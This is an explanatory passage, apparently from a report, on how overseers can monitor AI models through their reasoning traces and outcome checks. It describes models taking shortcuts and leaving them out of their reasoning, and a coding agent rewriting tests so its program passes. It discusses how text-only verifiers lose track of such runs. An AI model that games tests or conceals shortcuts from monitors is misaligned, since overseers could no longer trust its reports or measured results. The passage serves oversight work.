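These views are compatible if the answer differs between models. Even after the accidental penalty, Google's model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning was still useful. But a result for one model is weak evidence about the next, so an overseer should test each new version. One way is to collect cases where the solution or a log of the model's actions proves that it took a shortcut, and measure the share of reasoning traces that mention it. If that share falls from one version to the next, the reasoning has become a less reliable guide, even if the measured error rates have improved.

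Outcome-based rates can also be wrong, because a shortcut often works by corrupting the measurement of the outcome. If a coding agent rewrites the tests so that its program passes, the run will count as a success in any false alarm rate based on those tests. The outcome has to be measured with something the model can't influence, such as a temperature log from the fridge or tests that the agent never sees.

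Limits on outcomes also need recalibration when models start to write less about their shortcuts, because a verifier that reads only the text will then give bad runs lower risk scores than it gave similar runs before. Calibrating on recent outcomes can restore the limit, but the check will have to flag more good runs to meet it unless the verifier also has access to the model's actions.
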